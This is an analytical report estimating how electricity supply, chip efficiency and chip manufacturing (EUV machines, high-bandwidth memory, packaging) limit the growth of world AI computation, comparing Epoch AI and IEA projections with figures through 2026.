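# Physical and energy limits on the growth of world AI computation this century

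## What world AI computation consists of and how large it is

World AI computation is the arithmetic that computers perform to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it takes place in data centres, on chips built for the purpose, and the combined capacity of those chips has grown two- to threefold in most recent years. Ten more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would multiply it almost ten thousand times. Growth at that rate must eventually meet a physical limit, whether a shortage of electricity or chip factories, the minimum energy that each operation requires, or the rate at which the Earth can shed heat into space. How near those limits are depends on how much computation exists today and what drives its growth, and the answers to both questions depend on the unit used to measure computation.

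### Operations, bits and the H100

The basic unit of AI computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, the number done per second, measures its speed. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that everyone on Earth doing one calculation a second would need about 400 million years to finish, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

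FLOPs differ in precision, the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store each number. An operation on 4-bit numbers needs far less circuitry than one on 16-bit numbers, but each counts as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Sixteen bits was the usual format for training for years and remains a common yardstick. Eight bits is now widespread both for running models and for training them at the major laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips that the main designers have sold. Four-bit formats are used mainly to run finished models on the newest chips.

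A count of FLOP/s can rise just because chips use shorter number formats. Going from 32 bits to 8 raises the nominal count about fourfold. The industry has already taken most of that gain, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the peak rate, so a fleet's total in H100-equivalents is roughly the same in any format. The format matters only when converting that total back to operations, because an H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits and about half that, 10^15,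 at 16 bits. The calculations that follow use the 16-bit rate, and doubling their results gives the 8-bit values.

These figures are specifications on paper. Memory and traffic between chips also limit the speed of real workloads, and an index that accounts for them can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s has thus recently understated progress for at least that kind of work, but physical limits are still easiest to state in FLOP/s.

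### Power multiplied by efficiency

A watt is one joule of energy per second. If a machine's energy efficiency is the number of operations it does for each joule, then the seconds and joules cancel and

computation (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × efficiency (FLOP per joule).

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at a rated power of 700 watts, so its efficiency is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. By definition, computation per second equals power times efficiency, whether for one chip, a building or the whole world. It can therefore grow only by using more power, as when more chips of the same kind are run, or by using better chips that do more with each joule. The growth factors multiply, so if power doubles while efficiency improves by 40%, computation grows 2.8-fold. The supply of electricity limits power, and the physics of silicon transistors limits efficiency.

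A data centre's computing capacity depends on both its power and its efficiency, as two of the largest show. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had 1,037. Colossus 2 had 20% more power but 80% more computing capacity, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000, because its hardware was more efficient. It needed about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,270 at New Carlisle, which Amazon filled with its own Trainium2 chips.

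### Ceilings and rate limits

There are two kinds of limits on computation, and people often confuse them in arguments. A ceiling is a level that computation cannot exceed under stated assumptions, such as that computers stay on Earth or keep using today's kind of transistor. A rate limit bounds how fast computation can grow. For example, the time it takes to build a chip factory limits how fast computation can grow, but not how many factories the world could eventually have.

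How soon AI computation reaches a ceiling depends on its growth rate. A ceiling a thousand times above the present level is about ten doublings away. Computation would reach it in about seven and a half years if it doubled every nine months, or in about twenty years if some limit on the growth rate stretched the doubling time to two years.

Much of the interest in either kind of limit comes from the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because this definition is based on effects rather than a test score or a quantity of FLOP, it doesn't specify how much computation transformative AI requires. A rate limit that slows growth in the next few years could delay transformative AI, but a ceiling far above the computation it needs cannot prevent it and would only affect later developments.

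### The world stock

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, whose chips would together draw over 10 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). The identity gives a quick check. Treat the whole stock as 15 million actual H100s:

- 15 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s
- 15 × 10^6 chips × 700 W = 1.05 × 10^10 W, or 10.5 GW

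At that peak speed, which no real fleet sustains, all the chips together could do the 10^26 operations of a frontier training run in under two hours. The power figure agrees with Epoch's even though most of the chips are not H100s, because more and less efficient chips roughly offset each other. The ratings in Epoch AI's sales table imply about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's older A100 and only about 410 for Google's TPU v6e.

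The 10 GW figure covers only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and power conversion, which gives about 30 GW for all the chips sold through 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The same multiplier lowers the H100's efficiency from 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule to roughly 6 × 10^11 when all the electricity entering the site is counted. Estimates of how much computation a given electricity supply could support should use this lower figure. Both power totals are capacities. Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

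The latest published total, from Epoch AI, is higher, at 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through the end of 2025. Part of the difference from the January figure is probably due to sales in the final quarter. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales, shows about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped between October and December 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.96 million of these and Google just under 1 million, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei each supplied much less. Subtracting that quarter's shipments leaves 15.7 million, which is also a fair guess at how many were running at the turn of the year, since Epoch assumes about three months between sale and operation.

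Two calculations put world AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026 at about 40 million H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The first uses quarterly sales, which have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. If that growth continues from the 4.5 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, sales in the next three quarters will be roughly 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million. Adding these to the 20.2 million at the end of 2025 gives 42 million. The second multiplies the 15.7 million at the end of September 2025 by the 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity that Epoch reported in November, which gives 41 million. The two calculations share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

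Chip companies rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them using methods described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue from AI chips by estimated average prices. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, and estimates a price from component costs and profit margins. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Two campuses appear to hold a total of 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI judges to be about half of all those deployed, so it estimates 2.5 million overall. Nvidia's figures have the best evidence and make up well over half the total, which makes the total more reliable. Even so, the top of most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges is about twice the bottom. The count excludes smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and it does not subtract retired chips.

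A factor-of-two error would be serious for an investor, but it matters less for physical limits because one doubling takes about nine months at current rates.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20–30% of world AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

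### Whether growth is slowing

Two Epoch AI estimates from 2026 seem to show a slowdown in the growth of AI computing capacity. In January, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. A summary of that work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% range of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. In October, Epoch AI reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

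Both estimates are based on sales, although their wording suggests that one concerns the stock of chips and the other the flow of new ones. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes a method note showing that Epoch fitted the January trend to the quantities sold each quarter. The estimates differ because they cover different periods. The January trend starts in 2022 and includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. The October trend starts in 2024. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth compound to 37.5-fold over three years, an average of 3.3-fold a year. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and growth slowed around the end of 2023.

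The stock's growth responds to such a change with a delay, because the stock still contains the chips from the boom. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold, and by November 2026 the stock's annual growth had slowed to 2.6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. Then 60% of all the capacity ever sold will be less than a year old, so ignoring retired chips causes little error.

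| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Quarterly sales, all makers | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Quarterly sales, all makers | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| World stock | 2025 | 3-fold | 7–8 months |
| World stock | year to autumn 2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |

Epoch AI found some sign that growth has slowed again since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, Epoch AI reports that Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. The present pace also looks fairly ordinary next to an older Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's installed capacity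 grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, which makes 2023 the unusual year. A shortage of chips or power would appear in quarterly sales before it appeared in the installed stock, and sales so far do not clearly show one.

### How much of the growth is power

The largest single sites separate the effects of power and efficiency better than world totals do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months.

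By the identity, efficiency must account for the difference. Over 70 months at these rates, computing capacity doubles ten times and power seven times, which leaves three doublings for efficiency, one every 23 months. Each year, capacity grows 3.3-fold and power 2.3-fold, so efficiency improves by 43% (3.3/2.3 = 1.43).

This number is uncertain on its own. The trend in computing capacity rests on ten data points, and when Epoch varied them to simulate measurement error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year. At 2.3-fold, computation would have grown no faster than power, so efficiency would not have improved. The figures for computing capacity and power are also not independent, because for most sites Epoch estimates the power from satellite images and permits, then multiplies it by the efficiency of the chips it believes are inside to get the capacity.

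Data on chips give similar but slightly lower figures. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which would double it in about 25 months. Epoch AI also pairs the 40% figure with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which actually corresponds to 29% a year. Its own example is closer to the slower rate, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the power of OpenAI's fleet rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Computing capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold, or 34% a year.

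It therefore seems safer to assume that efficiency improves by 30–40% a year than by 43%. Either way, increases in power account for most of the growth in computation, with seven of every ten doublings at the largest sites and closer to eight in ten at OpenAI. If efficiency stopped improving, the largest sites would have to double their power every seven months instead of every ten to keep computation growing at its past rate.

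## Electricity supply: the projections of Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency

Since extra power accounts for most of the growth in AI computation, electricity is the obvious place to look for a limit. The most cited projections come from Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries. Epoch AI starts from the amount of computation that AI developers want and asks whether they could find the power for it. The IEA starts from the number of servers it expects manufacturers to ship and calculates how much electricity those servers will use.

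### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered only technical feasibility and largely set aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. At that pace, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would permit.

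| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread over several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays during training) | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

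Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit on further growth, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting hardware, each chip needed 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 GW if nothing else changed, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this. Chips would do four times as much work per joule, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last three times as long, spreading the same energy over more days. Together these changes would divide the power by 24, leaving about 6 GW.

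Only the fourfold gain in chips' energy efficiency comes from a trend that can continue. Developers can switch to 8-bit numbers only once, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any training run would exceed a year, because better methods and chips would make a longer run obsolete. In Epoch AI's projection, the power used by the largest run grows about 2.4-fold a year until 2030. Once shorter numbers and longer runs offer no further gains, fourfold annual growth in computation requires 3.1 times as much power each year, assuming chips' energy efficiency improves by 28% a year, the rate Epoch AI used.

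The estimate of 1–5 GW at one site came from plans that companies were already discussing. The range for several sites started from the capacity of American data centres, about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW in 2030 at 15% growth a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI had at the end of 2023. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and put four-fifths of its share into a single training run, the run would have 8 GW. Uncertainty at each step widens this to 2–45 GW.

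Companies can spread a training run over several sites because each site can process its own part of the data and exchange results with the others only at the end of each step. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model this way. Epoch AI judged that companies could lay enough optical fibre between sites at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

### Why latency limits single runs only

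Training consists of many steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, calculate how far its outputs were off, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The next step can't begin until those adjustments are ready, and moving data between chips takes some minimum time, however many chips there are. Developers can do more useful work in each step by using a larger batch, but past a certain size the additional data improves the model very little. The most computation a run can use well is therefore the number of steps that fit into it multiplied by the most useful work one step can do.

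Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connects data centres across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each training step needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore allows about 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens a step, the model could train on about 10^16 tokens. Under a standard rule for matching a model's size to its data, this would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times as much computation as the run that Epoch AI forecast for 2030.

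Latency doesn't limit world computation, because separate training runs don't have to wait for each other, and neither do the millions of copies of finished models that answer users. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it lasts. Single runs can therefore grow faster than world capacity for a while by taking a larger share of it. If runs grow fourfold a year and world capacity 2.5-fold, a run would need all the capacity in the world after about eight years.

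### What companies had built by late 2026

A later forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, put the largest training run of 2030 at 4–16 GW. This is within the earlier range of 2–45 GW but excludes its lower end.

By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.25 GW for its computing hardware. This put it near the bottom of the projected range of 1–5 GW for a single site, four years early. If the record for power at one site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 4 GW in spring 2028, 5 GW that summer and 16 GW around the end of 2029. A company could reach those figures sooner by combining sites.

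Colossus 2 could also perform a training run as large as the fourfold trend requires. If the trend reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, it passes through about 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. The site's chips have a combined peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and even at a third of that speed they would finish such a run in under three weeks. Recent frontier runs have been smaller, at around 10^26 FLOP, so something other than the power at the largest site must determine their size.

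The forecast for total AI power has turned out too low. An estimate of the present total can start from the stock at the end of 2025, with all overheads included:

- 30 GW / 20.2 million H100-equivalents = about 1,490 watts each at the end of 2025
- 1,490 W / 1.35^0.75 = about 1,190 watts nine months later, if efficiency improves by 35% a year
- 1,190 W × 40 million = about 47 GW at the end of September 2026

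The United States has 72% of computing capacity, which suggests about 34 GW of power for AI there. AI in the United States therefore seems to have reached in 2026 roughly the 30 GW that was Epoch AI's central estimate of what would be feasible in 2030. The comparison is rough, because shares of computing capacity and of power can differ and some of the chips may not yet have a data center to house them. Epoch AI had described its estimate as conservative because it based feasibility on what utilities and analysts expected to happen.

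### The IEA's projections

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 special report. Their use had been growing by 12% a year. In 2025 it grew by 17%, to 485 TWh, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

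The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little. It was 945 TWh in the agency's 2025 report and 950 TWh in the update, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Kitson reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) that the World Energy Outlook 2026, the agency's main annual publication, projects about 1,000 TWh. That figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans explains in *IEA* (2026) that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges without such backing. The projection depends on these assumptions and is little evidence of how much electricity data centres could get if their owners pushed harder.

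A year has 8,760 hours, so the projection converts to average power as follows:

- 1,000 TWh / 8,760 hours = 0.114 terawatts, or 114 GW

The IEA expects world electricity use to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would use 3% of the 2030 total.

The agency also published higher and lower cases in 2025. In the highest, Lift-Off, data centres' electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh (142 GW). By 2035, the cases range from 700 TWh (80 GW), if companies adopt AI slowly and supply chains stay tight, to more than 1,700 TWh (194 GW).

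Much of this electricity is used for purposes other than AI, such as storing files, running websites and hosting companies' ordinary software. One of the IEA's two ways of separating out AI's share is to count accelerated servers, which contain AI chips or similar processors. The agency expects their electricity use to grow by 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers, and this growth to account for almost half of the 530 TWh increase in data centres' annual use between 2024 and 2030. Those figures imply that accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024 and will use about 315 TWh in 2030, excluding cooling and other overheads.

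The other way is to count whole data centres that focus on AI. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA projects that it will triple by 2030. All data centres added 70 TWh in 2025, so unless use in other data centres fell, the AI-focused ones used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. Tripling the 2025 figure gives at most 630 TWh in 2030. On the IEA's numbers, AI will use between a third and two-thirds of data-centre electricity in 2030, or roughly 36 to 72 GW on average.

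### Why the projections differ

The projections differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI usually gives the peak power that a site or a fleet of chips can draw, and its 2024 work focused mainly on the largest single training run. The IEA gives average consumption for all data centres worldwide. For AI alone in 2030, the two are fairly close. *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use 1.2% of world electricity if their use grows 1.6-fold a year, and suggests that they could easily exceed 2%. Using the IEA's figure for world demand, 1.2% to 2% is about 400 to 670 TWh.

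The two projections agree partly by luck. Epoch AI combined fast growth with a starting point that was too low, according to its own later count of chips, while the IEA combined slower growth with a higher starting point. For AI to reach 1.2% of world electricity use in 2030 by growing 1.6-fold a year, it would have to have used only about 40 TWh in 2025. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would use that much in less than three months if they ran at 70% of their maximum power.

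The main disagreement is about future growth. Tripling in five years means growth of 25% a year. World AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so with efficiency improving 35% a year, power use grows about 1.9-fold a year. The IEA's own satellite tracking shows a similar pace of construction. The IEA reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of "AI factories", data centres built specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth of at least 2.1-fold a year.

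The IEA expects this boom to slow. Its model starts with industry projections of server shipments and allows for constraints on supply. Spencer and Singh argue that shortages throughout the supply chain have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite record investment. They add that the largest technology companies' spending plans for 2026 will absorb almost all the cash from their operations, so further growth depends on how much lenders and shareholders will provide. In *AI in 2030*, by contrast, Epoch AI assumes that a trend will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

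Each approach has some evidence in its favour. Data-centre electricity use grew in 2025 about as much as the IEA had projected, but the stock of AI chips has grown much faster than in Epoch AI's cautious 2024 forecast. A 50% rise in the electricity used by AI-focused data centres in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a tripling of the stock of chips that year. Better chips explain only part of the difference. Either many chips were sold well before they were switched on, or one set of estimates is wrong.

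The next two years should show which projection is more accurate. The fleet of September 2026 would draw about 33 GW on average if it ran at 70% of its maximum power. If that doubles every year, AI alone will reach 114 GW in the summer of 2028, which is the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2030.

### What slows new supply

The price of electricity is not the main obstacle. An AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, according to Spencer and Singh, while Epoch AI put the cost of building a gas power plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt. An AI company could pay several times the going rate for a power plant and add little to its total cost. Epoch AI concluded that developers could afford to build almost any amount of generation, though building more than about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

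A company can build a data centre in two to three years, but in many places it may wait five to ten years for a connection to the grid, as Spencer and Singh report. Grid operators must first check that the local network can carry the extra load, and they often have to reinforce it. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years. Epoch AI found in 2024 that transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another, could take up to two years to deliver. By 2026 the average delivery time was two to three years.

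The outlook for gas has worsened most. Epoch AI had counted gas plants among the quickest to build, at under two years. Orders for gas turbines then rose by 70% in 2025, and a buyer may now wait around five years for delivery, so a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 might not arrive until the end of 2031. The delay matters most in the United States, where, according to Kitson, the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in 2030.

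Long queues for turbines haven't yet stopped AI's electricity supply from growing. New buyers face a five-year wait, but factories can still deliver turbines every month to customers who ordered earlier, and AI companies can outbid most other customers for a place in the queue. They can also use spare capacity in existing power plants. American plants have a capacity of about 1,200 GW but generated only 477 GW on average in 2023, because the grid must be able to meet the highest demand of the year. A data centre that agrees to use less power when demand peaks can draw on this spare capacity the rest of the time, and some grid operators could offer it a faster connection in return.

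Many American developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. A grid can cover for one failed plant with hundreds of others, but an isolated data centre needs its own spares. Spencer and Singh estimate that it must build 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, which adds to the demand for turbines. The load of an AI data centre can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, faster than gas plants can easily follow, so operators are installing batteries to absorb the swings. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas for data centres by 2030, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building.

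Solar power with batteries avoids the wait for turbines, and Epoch AI estimated that developers can build a solar farm in under two years. The farm must be large, however, because even in a sunny region it produces only about a quarter of its rated output averaged over day and night. A steady 1 GW therefore requires around 4 GW of panels, and about 16 GWh of batteries to last 16 hours without much sun. Cloudy weeks require more panels and batteries, or a backup source. Technology companies already have contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of data centres' present consumption. These contracts pay for electricity that enters the grid when the sun shines or the wind blows, so the data centre still needs a grid connection and some other source at night. New nuclear designs will contribute little this decade, since the first small reactors that data-centre operators have agreed to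 buy power from should start around 2030.

Local opposition also delays data centres and may stop some of them, but it is a political limit rather than a physical one.

### How long until AI needs a tenth of the world's electricity

The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,200 GW. An AI fleet that draws 33 GW uses 1% of that. Its power would have to double 3.3 times to reach 10% of today's supply and 4.9 times to reach 30%. At the recent growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, AI's power doubles in a little over a year. Doubling every two years would be a marked slowdown. The table shows when AI would reach these shares at each rate, and how much computing capacity it would then have if efficiency keeps improving by 35% a year.

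| AI's power doubles every | 10% of today's electricity (320 GW) | 30% of today's electricity (970 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| year | early 2030, 1 × 10^24 FLOP/s | summer 2031, 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s |
| two years | spring 2033, 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s | mid-2036, 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s |

If AI's actual consumption today is half or twice the 33 GW assumed here, each date moves one doubling time later or earlier, respectively. The capacity figures for later dates are less reliable because they assume that efficiency improves steadily for up to ten years. At the IEA's pace of a tripling every five years, AI would not reach 10% until about 2037.

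The difficulty in supplying AI with 10% of the world's electricity is speed rather than any physical limit. The ultimate ceiling is far higher, since sunlight brings the Earth tens of thousands of times as much power as people generate as electricity. The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, equivalent to an extra 126 GW of average power each year for all purposes, including factories, electric cars and air conditioning. If AI's power use doubles every year from 33 GW, it will grow by 33 GW in the first year, 66 GW in the second and 132 GW in the third. In that third year, from autumn 2028 to autumn 2029, AI alone would need slightly more new electricity than the IEA expects the whole world to add. With a doubling time of two years, that would not happen until about 2033, leaving time to order turbines, build transmission lines and expand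 transformer factories.

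## Chip manufacturing: the memory shortage of 2026 and the pace of new factories

New power stations add to AI computation only if there are chips to use their electricity. Sales of AI chips, measured by computing capacity, have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Some of this growth comes from better designs and new factories, and the rest from factories that have switched from supplying phones and personal computers to supplying AI. Reassigning a production line is much quicker than building one, but it can continue only until most lines supply AI.

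### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, builds many identical circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre processes that leading AI chips use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. In early 2024, TSMC could make about 2.2 million such wafers a year, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast interview in March 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Fabs take longer partly because the building must replace all its air about every three seconds to remove tiny particles that would ruin the chips.

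The fab prints the circuits by lithography. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes it to light patterned by a stencil called a mask, and adds or removes material. A wafer of 3-nanometre chips goes through these steps about 70 times. About 20 of the patterns are so fine that they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Inside each machine, a laser strikes droplets of tin to make them emit the light, and a series of nearly perfect mirrors directs it onto the wafer.

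An EUV machine costs $300–400 million. ASML shipped 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard machines in its second-quarter results. Building and testing one used to take about 22 weeks, and The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. ASML then takes the machine apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many more months.

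The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. AI chip designers spent around $30 billion on HBM in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of their spending on components by the end of that year, up from 52% in early 2024. A new memory fab takes about two years to build.

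Ordinary memory is a poor substitute for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it supplies data so slowly that the processor would spend most of its time waiting. A processor exchanges data with its memory through its edges, whose length is limited. By Patel's figures, one of the newest HBM stacks delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 13 millimetres of edge, while ordinary memory delivers at most about 0.13 terabytes a second through the same length.

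The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the HBM on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC does almost all of this work, using a process called CoWoS. It could package 14,000–15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Two years later it could package 70,000–80,000, or about 900,000 a year, according to industry estimates collected by the website Penchan. These rough estimates suggest that packaging capacity can double in a year, much faster than wafer capacity can grow.

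### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether chip supply would limit training runs by 2030 and judged packaging and HBM to be the tightest bottlenecks. Capacity for both was on course to grow by 30% to 100% a year, so it projected the same range for AI chips.

Wafers looked plentiful, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would need only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. Epoch AI therefore expected wafer output to grow by just 5–20% a year and assumed that AI would get about a fifth of it. It then divided the chips among competing developers, set some aside to serve users, and reached a central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. If AI took all of TSMC's most advanced wafers, about ten times as much computation would be possible.

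The ranking was right for 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI.

The packaging shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Packaging capacity then seems to have grown faster than the 60% a year TSMC had announced. By 2026 memory was scarce, and so were wafers, which Epoch AI had thought the least pressing problem. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity for 2026, TSMC could offer only 5–10% extra. A Broadcom executive also called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

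A forecast based on a single bottleneck can therefore be too high or too low. Companies spend the most on fixing the worst shortage, and once they have fixed it, growth depends on whichever production step takes longest to expand.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for several years. Then demand from AI rose sharply. AI models keep a working record of the text they are processing, and this record grows with the text, so models that reason at length before answering need much more memory. Memory prices didn't reflect this need for about a year, according to Patel, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. He expects few useful new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix and Micron have said that the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030.

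Until the new fabs open, most of any additional memory for AI has to come out of the supply for other products. HBM is made from the same kind of wafer as the memory in phones and computers, but each wafer yields only about a quarter as much of it, so each extra gigabyte for AI leaves about four fewer for other buyers.

Those buyers have faced steep price rises. Patel estimates that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. Makers of cheap phones suffer more, because memory is a larger part of their costs and their profit margins are thinner.

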